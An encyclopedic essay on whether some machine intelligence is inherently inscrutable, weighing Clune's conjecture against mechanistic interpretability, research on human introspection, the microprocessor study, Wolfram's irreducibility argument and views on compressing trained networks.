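# Whether some machine intelligence is inherently inscrutable

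## The claim, and what a full explanation would be

Whether some machine intelligence is inherently inscrutable is a question in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI). A system is inscrutable in this sense if it is impossible to explain fully. A claim of inscrutability is incomplete unless it specifies for whom a full explanation is impossible, and whether it is impossible in practice or in principle. The question became pressing because the leading AI systems are neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples. Engineers write the learning procedure but not the steps by which the finished system reaches an answer, so they have to study those steps afterwards, much as biologists study an organism. Some researchers expect science to overcome this ignorance. Others suspect that it comes with intelligence itself, in machines and people alike.

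The AI researcher Jeff Clune, then at the University of Wyoming, voiced that suspicion in an interview with Will Knight (2017) for the *MIT Technology Review* article *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI*. When people give a reasonable-sounding explanation of something they did, Clune said, it "probably is incomplete", and the same "could very well be true for AI". It "might just be" in the nature of intelligence, he went on, that rational explanation reaches only a part of it, and that some of it is "just instinctual, or subconscious, or inscrutable". Every step carries a hedge, and the comparison with people is the only support he offers in the article. It is a conjecture. Knight drew a practical consequence from it: if Clune is right, people may at some stage have to trust a machine's judgment without a full account of it, or do without the machine. (The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom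 Knight also interviewed, advised against trusting a machine that explains itself no better than people do.)

Knight's article had cases that made the conjecture easy to believe. A team at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had trained a network called Deep Patient on the records of about 700,000 people. It predicted the onset of many illnesses well, including schizophrenia, which physicians find very hard to foresee. Joel Dudley, who led the team, could not say how the network did it. Clune's CV lists two degrees in philosophy before his doctorate in computer science.

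Clune moves from the claim that people cannot fully explain their own acts to the claim that some of intelligence is beyond rational explanation. The first claim is about the limits of self-report, which is what a person or system can say about how it reached an answer. The second doesn't follow from it, because it also covers what outside observers can explain. People cannot tell by introspection how they keep their balance, for example, yet physiologists can explain much of it. Clune's conclusion needs the further premise that whatever hides these processes from their owner also hides them from everyone else.

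### How a network learns, and why reading it is not enough

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Suppose the task is to tell whether a photograph contains a face. The input is a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. Each unit in the first layer, called a neuron, multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed rule:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

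Here the $x$'s are the inputs, the $w$'s are the weights, $b$ is a constant that the network also learns, and $f$ is the fixed rule, such as "replace any negative total with zero". The result $a$ is the neuron's activation. Activations are the intermediate numbers a network produces while it processes one input, so they change with every photograph, while the weights stay the same. Neurons in the next layer take these activations as their inputs, and the process repeats until the last layer produces a score for "face".

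At the start the weights are random and the scores are worthless. Training consists in running the network on photographs that people have already labelled, measuring the error $L$ between score and label, and working out by calculus how a small change in each weight would alter that error. Every weight then moves a little in the direction that reduces it:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

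where $\eta$ is a small step size. After very many repetitions the network gives right answers on the training photographs and, if all goes well, on photographs that were not among them. In the second case it generalises. At no point does a programmer write a rule about eyes or noses.

Anyone with access to the finished network can read every number in it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can measure a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and alter any part of it at will. They compare these researchers to a physicist who knew every particle and force and could move single atoms. Networks are still hard to understand. The physicist Steven Weinberg, quoted in Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, made the same point about a glass of water.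 A computer that tracked every molecule would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody could find turbulence or temperature in it without already knowing what to look for.

Neural networks are hard to explain partly because they are so large. *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, a 2016 Nautilus article by the neuroscientist Aaron Bornstein, reports that AlexNet, a 2012 network for labelling photographs, has over 60 million weights. Today's language models are much larger. Training also spreads what a network learns over many connections, so a single weight means little on its own. *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, a 2016 Scientific American article, quotes the machine-learning researcher Pierre Baldi on the parallel with the brain, where the first digit of a phone number is probably stored in "a bunch of synapses" rather than in one place.

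Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network by finding the algorithm that its weights carry out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field more strictly, requiring that an explanation concern the network itself and not the software around it, refer to things that really exist, trace causes from input to output without gaps, and be open to refutation.

Its basic unit is the feature, a pattern in the activations that represents something, such as a face or a place name. A feature usually does not correspond to a single neuron. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that performs one identifiable step or task.

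To find features, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{e}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of activations, each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the pattern for one feature, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly that feature is present, which is zero for most features on most inputs. The leftover $\mathbf{e}$ is error, and it is part of the unexplained remainder, the part of a network's activations or behaviour that an explanation does not account for. Using the method also means assuming, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress, that features are sparse and add up in this simple way.

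### Who cannot explain what, and how firmly

People who call a network inscrutable may be disagreeing about three separate matters without noticing.

Claims of inscrutability differ partly in who lacks the explanation, which may be the system itself, its makers, any human being, or any mind at all. Dmitry Malioutov, a research scientist at IBM, told Nautilus that he could not explain a network to the insurance company that had commissioned it, because the client's staff had no training in machine learning. Bornstein adds that such training might not have helped. The client eventually took a less accurate model made of rules its staff could follow. If lack of training had been the only obstacle, the network would have been inscrutable in practice only to the client. The roboticist Hod Lipson described a broader limit when he told Scientific American that computers may one day have as much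 difficulty explaining things to people as a person would have "explaining Shakespeare to a dog". That would be a limit on human minds, and some other kind of mind might still be able to follow. Whether a system can explain itself is a separate question, and people are no better placed than machines to do so. An essay on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) notes that people have no access to many of their own brain processes, even when they can track what goes in and what comes out.

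Claims of inscrutability also differ in what they say is unexplained, which may be how learning works in general, how one trained network works, or why it gave one particular output. It is possible to explain one of these without explaining the others. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student, was riding in a military vehicle steered by a network he had trained. The vehicle swerved as it approached a bridge. He tested the network on many images and found that it had been using the grass at the roadside as its guide, and the bridge had none. He had explained one output without a general account of the network or a theory of why training works.

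Finally, the claim can vary in strength. One version is that nobody has explained the network yet, which describes the current state of research. Another is that explaining it would take too much effort, a judgment that better tools could overturn. A third is that no description shorter than the network itself exists, which would permanently rule out an explanation for anyone who needs a shorter one. Bornstein cites a version of the third, that there may be no simpler model of the visual system than the visual system. Clune has made claims of different strengths. In 2016 he told Scientific American that the people who build neural networks understand them no better than they understand the brain, a claim about what the builders understood at the time. His 2017 remark is about the nature of intelligence, and he does not specify to whom an explanation would be inaccessible.

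Some current writers also leave open why machine intelligence is inscrutable. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) observes that neither users nor engineers can survey, in real time, the steps that lead to a language model's output, but it expressly leaves aside whether the cause lies in physical reality or in a calculation of costs and benefits. A defender of *inherent* inscrutability has to answer that question, because only an obstacle in principle would make the inscrutability inherent.

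### What would count as a full explanation

Whether a full explanation is possible depends on what counts as one, and researchers have not agreed on that. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reviewed the literature and concluded that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take in the whole model and work through every step of a prediction in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning procedure, for instance whether anyone can prove that training will settle on a unique solution. *Post-hoc* explanations, such as a highlighted region of an image or a verbal reason, can be useful without showing how the model works.

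Large networks are not simulatable. A person doing one multiplication a second, day and night, would need almost two years to process a single photograph, even using each of AlexNet's weights just once. But a big enough decision tree isn't simulatable either, and Lipton points out that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a deep tree. People lack all three kinds of transparency and offer post-hoc explanations instead, so the common remark that humans can at least explain themselves relies on a different meaning of "interpretable" from the one people apply to machines. A decade after Lipton's paper, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept" and sorts models by his three kinds of transparency.

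A more promising standard for explaining a network that nobody could simulate by hand comes from the vision scientist David Marr. In 1982 he distinguished three levels at which one can analyse a machine that processes information, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply them to neural networks. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers which representations the machine uses and the steps by which it transforms them. The implementation level covers how physical parts carry out those steps. A trained network is implemented as matrix multiplications on computer chips, and researchers know essentially all of that implementation. Most of what they don't know is at the algorithmic level.

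A description at that level has to be shorter than the thing it describes, or it would explain nothing. This is the idea of explanation as compression. A table of an idealised pendulum's positions over an hour could have thousands of entries, but one equation and the starting conditions reproduce them all and also give the positions in the next hour. This works because the data contain a regularity. Pure noise contains none, so nothing shorter reproduces it and there is nothing to understand. An explanation also has to be in a form that somebody can grasp. A zip file is a compression of a document, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark, but it doesn't help anyone understand the document better. Finally, an explanation has to predict new cases as well as reproduce known ones. A list of a network's answers to a thousand photographs is far smaller than the network, but it contains no information about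 what the network will do with the next photograph.

The explanation should also describe the algorithm that this particular network uses, because two algorithms can give the same answers by different routes, as long multiplication and repeated addition do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore separate behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network agree in their outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps of the explanation also closely match the network's activations layer by layer. In what follows, "faithful" means the second kind. The match will rarely be exact, and they quote Dmitry Vaintrob's saying that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". An exact match would have to include the noise as well as the algorithm. So a full explanation of a trained network would be a faithful account of its algorithm, much shorter than the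 weights, that predicts the network's behaviour on new inputs to a stated precision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of any network that generalises, which is one of the main points in dispute.

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, supplied the most exact definition of the opposite condition. He was writing about computer simulations. Let $R(P)$ be the elements of a process $P$ that matter for knowing or justifying its result (he calls them "epistemically relevant"), and let $K_X(t)$ be what an agent $X$ knows at time $t$. In these symbols, which are not his, $P$ is epistemically opaque to $X$ at $t$ when

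$$R(P) \not\subseteq K_X(t)$$

and *essentially* epistemically opaque to $X$ when this holds in every state of knowledge that the nature of $X$ allows. Plain opacity can disappear as the agent learns. Essential opacity cannot, although San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that even it comes in degrees: an agent may be able to reduce it down to a floor that its own capacities set.

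Whether a network is essentially opaque then depends on which elements are relevant. If every multiplication counts, a large network is essentially opaque to all human beings, but so is an ordinary weather forecast, even though meteorologists wrote its equations. That is true but not very interesting, and it cannot be what Clune had in mind. If only the steps of the algorithm count, the answer depends on whether there is an algorithm shorter than the arithmetic. Humphreys allows that a better description can make this kind of difference. He writes that if mathematicians found exact solutions for equations that now need a simulation, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear.

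### A network that recognises faces

In 2015 Jason Yosinski, Clune and other co-authors published a tool that displays what individual neurons in a network respond to. Bornstein describes Yosinski sitting in front of a webcam and picking out a neuron that "seems to respond to faces". The tool indicated that darker eyes and rosier lips would have made it respond more strongly. "This neuron detects faces" is a very short description of a part that depends on a great many weights. If the description held up, it would be a good piece of an explanation at Marr's algorithmic level.

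Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, doubted that it did. She told Bornstein that a complex model admits many explanations, and a researcher may pick the one he wants to be correct. Yosinski had a partial reply. His program started from random static and altered the image pixel by pixel until a chosen neuron responded as strongly as possible. This produced ghostly but recognisable caricatures of the right objects, but only while the program kept to images with the statistics of real photographs. Without that restriction it ended in static, which the network labelled with maximum confidence. So a label such as "face", judged as a compression that must predict new cases, may do well on photographs and fail on other images.

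Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, give three tests for whether a pattern of activations represents something. In the case of faces, the pattern would have to carry information about whether a face is present. The network would also have to use that information, so that removing it damages performance. Finally, inserting the pattern while the network processes a picture without a face would have to make the network more likely to treat the picture as a face. Yosinski's demonstrations bear on the first test, since they show what activates the neuron, but not what the rest of the network does with its output. Researchers have since shifted mostly from single neurons to features spread over many neurons, but the same tests apply.

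Suppose a face circuit passed all three, and researchers could follow it from pixels to score. They could then explain why the network found a face in a given photograph, so that output would no longer be inscrutable to them, in practice or in principle. The rest of the network might still be inscrutable, and the network would still be unable to output an explanation, because it produces only labels.

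People can similarly recognise a friend at once without being able to say how. In studies that began in 1992, neuroscientists established that a brain region called the fusiform face area responds reliably to faces, which nobody could have learned by introspection. Knowing where the region is falls far short of knowing its algorithm, so the finding leaves Clune's wider conjecture open. But it does count against inferring that nobody can find out what a brain's owner cannot report.

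## The argument that intelligence includes skill nobody can put into words

Philosophers had thought for decades about skills people can't explain, and their work supports a fuller argument than the few sentences Clune gave Knight. Michael Polanyi held that "we can know more than we can tell", and called such knowledge tacit. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) explain in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that he meant people can perform skilled activities without being able to describe what they are doing, and can make fine distinctions without being able to say what they base them on. Ito, in *The limits of explainability*, gives the example of an expert skier who cannot explain what she does, and nobody learns to ski just by reading instructions.

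The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of attempts to program intelligence as a set of rules, argued that experts stop following the rules they relied on as beginners and respond directly to the situation in front of them. If he was right, experts cannot state the rules behind their skill because there are none.

Applied to machines, these ideas yield the following argument for Clune's position:

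1. People make skilled judgements that they cannot account for.
2. They acquired these skills through practice and examples, which is why they have no rules to report.
3. Trained networks also acquire their skill from examples.
4. So part of a trained network's skill may also escape rational explanation.

Thomson, van Stein and colleagues (2023) come close to this in *The Opaque Nature of Intelligence and the Pursuit of Explainable AI*. They review methods for explaining AI systems and human decisions, find both inadequate, and conclude that the opacity of intelligent decision-making "may be intrinsic". Ito's version is weaker. He expects that machines with learned intuition may suggest things that they cannot *initially* explain, or that people cannot grasp with *current* theories and tools. Such machines would be inscrutable to people in practice, perhaps only temporarily.

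The skier and the network learn in only loosely similar ways. Ito himself points out that image-labelling networks need huge numbers of examples, whereas a small child who watches an adult bump into a closet door a few times works out what the adult wants and opens the door. But the argument requires only that neither the skier nor the network learned by being given rules, which is true.

### What people get wrong about their own reasons

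People explain their judgements fluently. In 2018 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that asking people to explain such decisions makes them invent a story. He made the point more mildly in a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, with the example of a writer who is halfway through a sentence when a word comes to mind because it fits. The writer has no idea why it came, and any story the writer makes up later has "probably got some element of truth but definitely not the whole story".

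Psychologists have tested claims of this kind. Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research and added a series of small studies, the best known of which took place in a shop. Under the guise of a consumer survey, they showed 52 passersby four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked which pair was the best quality and why. From left to right, the pairs attracted 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, according to Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani's *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it could have affected the choice, virtually everyone said no.

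Choosing among identical stockings is hardly a skill, so the study alone is weak evidence about skilled judgement. An older experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe is more relevant. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds of this hint, they tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it. When asked how they got the idea, they gave answers like "It just dawned on me". A psychology professor reported picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned Maier's hint, and even they may not have remembered its effect. Maier had also shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the useful one. All of them credited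 the useless hint and denied that the useful one had played any part.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked why they did something judge which causes would be plausible, much as a stranger would, rather than consulting a memory of the process. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on a job applicant. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and then reported how each detail had affected their ratings. Other women, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect their own judgments. In the correlations below, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means none, and −1 means perfect disagreement.

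| Rating | Readers' reports and the true effects | Readers' reports and the outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

The readers and the outsiders were equally accurate about intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count. On the other three ratings, the readers' accuracy was about nil, yet they still agreed with the outsiders. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even a correct report is no evidence of inner access unless it is more accurate than what an outsider could have guessed.

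In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues showed that the reason a person gives for a choice is sometimes not even part of the real one. They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that people missed 87% of these swaps at the time, and that 70% remained undetected after the experiment had ended. The experimenters' own summary, in *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010), is that people detected no more than 26% across all conditions. Some people explained their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had, which cannot have been their reason for choosing the other face.

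The experimenters called this choice blindness. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that explanations of swapped and unswapped choices did not differ significantly in how certain or specific they were, among other markers. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* describes the effect as widely replicated, including for consumer and moral choices.

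The evidence has limits. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that their studies don't show people could *never* report accurately, for instance if they were trained to introspect and interrupted while deciding. *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, a more recent study, offers pupil measurements and behavioural evidence that people covertly detect some of the swaps they fail to report. The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tests whether shoppers know the causes of their choices, which is not a matter for introspection. A shopper may know perfectly well what she was thinking as she decided without knowing what caused her decision. This is a fair defence of introspection, but an explanation of the choice would still have to include the causes.

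### From "cannot say" to "cannot be explained"

The evidence supports a good part of the argument's first step, but the same experiments count against the further conclusion that nobody can explain the skill. The psychologists knew that position had influenced the shoppers, even though the shoppers did not. Hinton's example is similar. The writer has no idea why the word came to mind, but Hinton explains it, at least in outline, by saying that learned patterns of neural activity in effect draw analogies with much else that the writer knows.

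Nisbett and Wilson admit that they were "highly unsuccessful" at predicting which influences would matter, and no more accurate than the people they studied. They learned which ones did by changing one thing at a time and comparing the results. They could not say for certain why position mattered, but suggested that shoppers may be in the habit of looking at everything before they choose. But one later study found the bias only when people were in a hurry, and later research in American supermarkets found a preference for the middle of the shelf.

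Nakajima and a different team then tested one possible cause of the bias, the hand people use to pick up items. They wrapped a blood-pressure cuff around one arm of each participant and had them pick goods from shelves that held four identical items in a row. The participants believed the study was about the link between their choices and their bodily state, but the cuff made them use the other hand without thinking about it. Those who used the right hand took 62% of their items from the rightmost position, and those who used the left hand took 63% from the leftmost. Nakajima and colleagues think hand use explains the bias in their own field studies and some others, though it may not explain the bias in the stockings study, where people only had to judge the items.

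This kind of explanation is still far from complete. It describes a tendency across a group, so it cannot establish why a particular shopper picked a particular pair. It also identifies only one influence on a judgement and leaves the rest unexplained. Someone who shares Clune's suspicion can accept all of these experiments and still maintain that no outsider will ever explain the whole judgement.

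Outsiders can, however, explain a trained network much more fully than a person, because some of what makes people hard to explain from outside is missing in machines. Researchers can rerun a network from the same state with a changed input, whereas nobody can return a shopper to the moment before she chose and move the stockings. This lets researchers study a single output as well as a general tendency. Thomson and colleagues, who lean towards the view that opacity is intrinsic, acknowledge part of this difference. They write that brain recordings give only a fragmented picture and that scientists have limited knowledge of how brain activity develops and which aspects of it matter, "unlike in artificial neural networks".

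Knight reports an early case from 2015, when researchers at Google ran an image-recognition network in reverse so that it generated pictures of the things it had learned to recognise. Its dumbbells had a human arm attached. The pictures showed that the network mistakenly treated the arm as part of the dumbbell, which its makers had not intended and the network had no way to report.

Dreyfus's claim that experts follow no rules does not show that their skill is inscrutable. Something in an expert's brain and body still produces the right response, and it could have an explanation that is not a list of rules. The same is true of a neural network, which reaches each answer by a definite series of calculations. Whether that series has a description people could use is still an open question.

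### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

Being able to record and alter everything may not be enough to find such a description. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested this on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understood and that was used in early home computers such as the Apple I. The researchers applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a complete simulation of the chip. The chip has 3,510 transistors, tiny switches all of one type, and the simulation tracked every one of them and the voltage on every wire. In place of an animal's behaviour, the researchers observed the chip starting up the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

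Neuroscientists often learn what a part of the brain does by seeing what an animal loses when that part is damaged. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn, by jamming it in the "on" position, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, disabling any one of another 1,565 made no difference, and 186 were necessary for one game only. Transistors carry out simple operations, such as steps in adding two numbers, and a game fails if it happens to need one that is disabled, so a neuroscientist who concluded that some of these 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors" would be wrong.

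Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose switching followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, as neuroscientists look for neurons tuned to a stimulus. They found a few that followed it closely. Their paper shows five of these, but they knew from the chip's design that none of the five was directly involved in setting the brightness. Yosinski had much the same kind of evidence that a neuron detected faces.

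Other methods did somewhat better. When the researchers reduced the activity of the whole chip to six signals, some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. A statistical test for influence between regions found some of the connections and missed others. But none of these results amounted to the explanation that electrical engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out with parts such as adders, and stores the result.

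The study is strong evidence that complete access does not guarantee understanding. It is much weaker evidence for inherent inscrutability, because the chip has a full explanation that many people know. Jonas and Kording blame the methods, writing that neuroscientists "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking". They say it would have helped to make the chip repeat a single operation, so that the effect of damaging a part was easier to interpret, and that better methods of analysis could have searched for parts within parts. A better theory would have helped most obviously, since anyone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one.

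Researchers who study neural networks can do some of this. They choose the inputs, so they can design a task that isolates one operation, and they have since adopted tools that Jonas and Kording did not try, including the sparse autoencoder. Supplying the theory is harder. People know about adders because people designed them, and a small team laid out the whole chip in parts with separate jobs. Training does not require a network to have such parts. A defender of Clune can therefore say that the chip was an easy case, and that a trained network may have no comparable parts. Jonas and Kording suggest that the difficulty of understanding trained networks may be a sign that the brain is hard to understand too, if it learns by a similar step-by-step reduction of error.

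### Dennett's answer

Knight asked Daniel Dennett at Tufts University about the problem. Dennett was not surprised that people had built machines they did not understand. A chapter of his book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* suggests that intelligence, as it evolves, naturally creates systems that can do things their creators don't know how to do. He was interested in how to live wisely with such systems, and what standards to demand of them and of ourselves. He said that people who plan to rely on these machines should understand as well as they can how and why the machines give their answers, and should not trust a machine that "can't do better than us at explaining what it's doing".

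This is advice about when to rely on a machine, and it leaves open whether an explanation exists. A network that outputs only labels would fail Dennett's test even if researchers had worked out every step it takes. A machine that gave plausible accounts of itself might seem to pass even if nobody knew how it really worked. Experiments are needed to determine whether the accounts that language models give of themselves are accurate. People also explain themselves less well than Dennett's words may suggest. The women who read the job applicant's file explained their own ratings no better than outsiders who had never seen it, so a machine could do better than people and still explain itself badly.

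Thomson and colleagues, by contrast, question whether anyone needs explanations in order to trust a large and complex intelligent system, human or artificial. People do rely on experts with good records who cannot explain how they do their work. Dennett could refuse to rely on a machine that Thomson and colleagues were content to use, even if both sides agreed on every fact about how it works.

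## The argument that trained networks have no shorter description

Some researchers think a trained network is already about the shortest description of what it does, so its calculations often have no description that people could use. On this view, someone who followed the arithmetic behind an answer from beginning to end would know all there is to know about why the network gave it.

The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram argued for a view like this in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), based on experiments with programs far simpler than the neural networks used in practice.

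### Programs that happen to work

Adding the whole numbers from 1 to a million takes about a million steps, but the formula $n(n+1)/2$ gives the same total in three. Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* when it has no such shortcut and the only way to find its result is to run every step. He has long held that even very simple programs can be irreducible, and he wanted to know whether training tends to produce such programs.

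Wolfram began with cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of coloured cells that changes in steps. A fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. With three colours there are 27 possible combinations, so a rule is a list of 27 outcomes. Wolfram wanted a rule that would make a pattern grow from a single cell and die out after exactly 40 steps. He started from a blank rule, changed one outcome at random, and discarded the change if it took the pattern's lifetime further from 40. He then repeated the process. This is a crude form of training, where the 27 outcomes correspond to a network's weights and the distance from 40 corresponds to the error.

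The search succeeded, and different runs of random changes led to different rules. When Wolfram drew the patterns, nearly every one reached step 40 in a different way, and none seemed to use a procedure an engineer might have designed.

Wolfram's next system, which he calls a rule array, was closer to a neural network. Its cells are black or white, and each cell follows either rule 4 or rule 146 at each step. The choice of rule at each position corresponds to a weight. To find a pattern that lasted exactly 50 steps, he flipped one choice at a time and kept every flip that did not make the result worse. Again he found many solutions. A few needed only a handful of flips, but most looked as if they just happened to work.

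This problem also has a solution that anyone can follow. Rule 4 keeps an isolated black cell black and the cells around it white, so on its own it would preserve the starting cell forever. Rule 146 turns an isolated black cell white. The designer therefore uses rule 4 everywhere except at the one place and time where the cell should die, and uses rule 146 there. That explains the whole array, and the same method works for 500 steps. Wolfram points out that a person can easily build this solution by hand, but the random search normally misses it because it stops at the first arrangement that reaches the target, whether or not it is tidy.

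Harder tasks gave similar results. After 50,000 random changes, one array computed a simple mathematical function almost correctly, but Wolfram could identify no mechanism in it. He also compared arrays that compute small logical functions. The ones he built from a formula were understandable but considerably larger than the ones the search had found, and the smallest possible arrays were smaller still.

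Wolfram concludes that training does not construct mechanisms but picks out, from the enormous variety of complicated behaviour that simple programs produce, some piece that fits the task. He compares the result to a wall built from stones found lying around, whose pattern has no theory behind it because it depends on which stones were there. An observer can trace every step of a trained system but should not expect a "global human-level explanation" of why it works. Wolfram also thinks that forcing trained systems to be understandable would cut them off from irreducible computation, and so probably from much of their success.

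Wolfram allows for what he calls an important loophole. Every irreducible process contains pockets of reducibility, where an observer with limited computing power can find laws. Physicists can describe a gas by its large-scale behaviour without tracking each molecule, and the smooth curves that engineers see when they train large networks may be a similar regularity. Wolfram does not know whether such regularities would reveal anything about how a network processes information. So his view rules out a complete high-level account of a network but allows partial ones.

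### How far the small systems resemble networks

Wolfram's rule arrays are tiny, and he trained most of them by random mutation. For an array that had to keep a pattern alive for 30 steps, he instead tested every possible single change at each stage and made the best one, which is closer to how neural networks are trained. When he started from a uniform array, this method found a solution that he describes as very "mechanical". On the task of computing a mathematical function, it got stuck and found no satisfactory solution. The experiments therefore don't settle whether networks end up with unreadable solutions, since the readability of the result depended on the search, the starting point and the task.

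The lifetime tasks are also unusual in having a single input. An array has to keep one starting cell's pattern alive for 50 steps and is never tested on another input. A network that labels photographs has to generalise to new ones, and many researchers take success at this as a sign that it has picked up some structure.

Wolfram judged his results mostly by looking at pictures of them. A picture of all the transistors in the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied would probably have looked just as senseless, though the microprocessor had a full explanation. Wolfram doesn't prove that any of his trained systems is irreducible. He writes that they use what "we can expect to be" irreducible processes, an expectation based on his earlier work with simple programs.

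Even if Wolfram is right, irreducibility may rule out less than it appears to. A short algorithm can explain a process completely even though nobody can predict the outcome without running it. Someone who understands long multiplication, for example, still has to carry it out to learn the product of two large numbers. Irreducibility rules out a quicker route to the result, which matters most for predicting what a system will do over a long period. *The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies Wolfram's idea to a future AI with general abilities. According to the essay, the most efficient way to predict such a system is generally to run it in its exact environment, although coarser models have a realistic chance of making limited predictions that hold up in new conditions.

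### Complexity that comes from the world

Other researchers attribute the length of the description to what the network has learned. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Rich Sutton (2019) found the same pattern across seventy years of AI research, in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, and simpler methods with more computing power eventually overtook those programs. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He argued that people should stop looking for simple ways to think about them and should build only the methods that let a machine discover such contents itself.

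Sutton was advising engineers on what to build. He didn't claim that nobody could explain a network after training, and the history he recounts is weak evidence for that claim. Chess programmers who failed to write down in advance the knowledge a machine needed might still have recognised some of it in a machine that had learned it. But he does give a reason to expect a complete explanation to be long. If the world is endlessly complicated and the network has learned much about it, the explanation has to include what the network learned.

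*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) develops this idea. A programmer can write fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Students understand the code, but in Lillicrap and Kording's experience, nobody feels that they grasp how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

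Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the difference with two games. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows just three rules will never lose. No short set of rules is known for playing Go well. Its rules have what statisticians call a heavy tail, meaning that a player who has learned any small number of them could still improve a lot by learning the rest. Centuries of instructional books have not covered them all. A network that plays Go well must reflect that complexity, and Lillicrap and Kording expect a system with broader abilities to be even harder to compress, perhaps impossible. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. These facts don't follow from any principle, so a description of someone's knowledge has to list them.

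However, a list that cannot be shortened can still be easy to understand. Nobody can compress a telephone directory to a few lines, but one sentence can explain that it lists names in alphabetical order, each with its number. If a network stored facts about balloons by a simple and regular method, a short account of the method plus a long list of the facts would explain it well. Lillicrap and Kording similarly recommend separating compact principles from incompressible data, but they look for the principles in the learning procedure, not in the trained network. Whether trained networks also contain such principles is an empirical question.

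They leave open whether trained networks have a shorter description. Someone may one day find an intermediate language for describing these networks, they write, and the test would be whether engineers could use it to build a powerful network directly, without training. They also suggest that somebody might prove such a description impossible, or that an artificial mind might find one where people cannot.

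### A terabyte and a paragraph

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) base their argument on size in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, whereas an explanation that people can work with should ideally fit in short-term memory, which holds about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. The explanation would therefore have to be a billion times shorter than the network. They argue that if anyone managed this, it would suggest that the model hadn't needed to be so complex. They quote Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long before.

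Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that researchers can compress a model a great deal by picking out its main features, but they worry about what such a summary leaves out. Much of a model's complexity serves unusual cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and they think a failure in these cases would often do harm. An explanation that covers only typical inputs would therefore be least useful for the cases people most need to understand.

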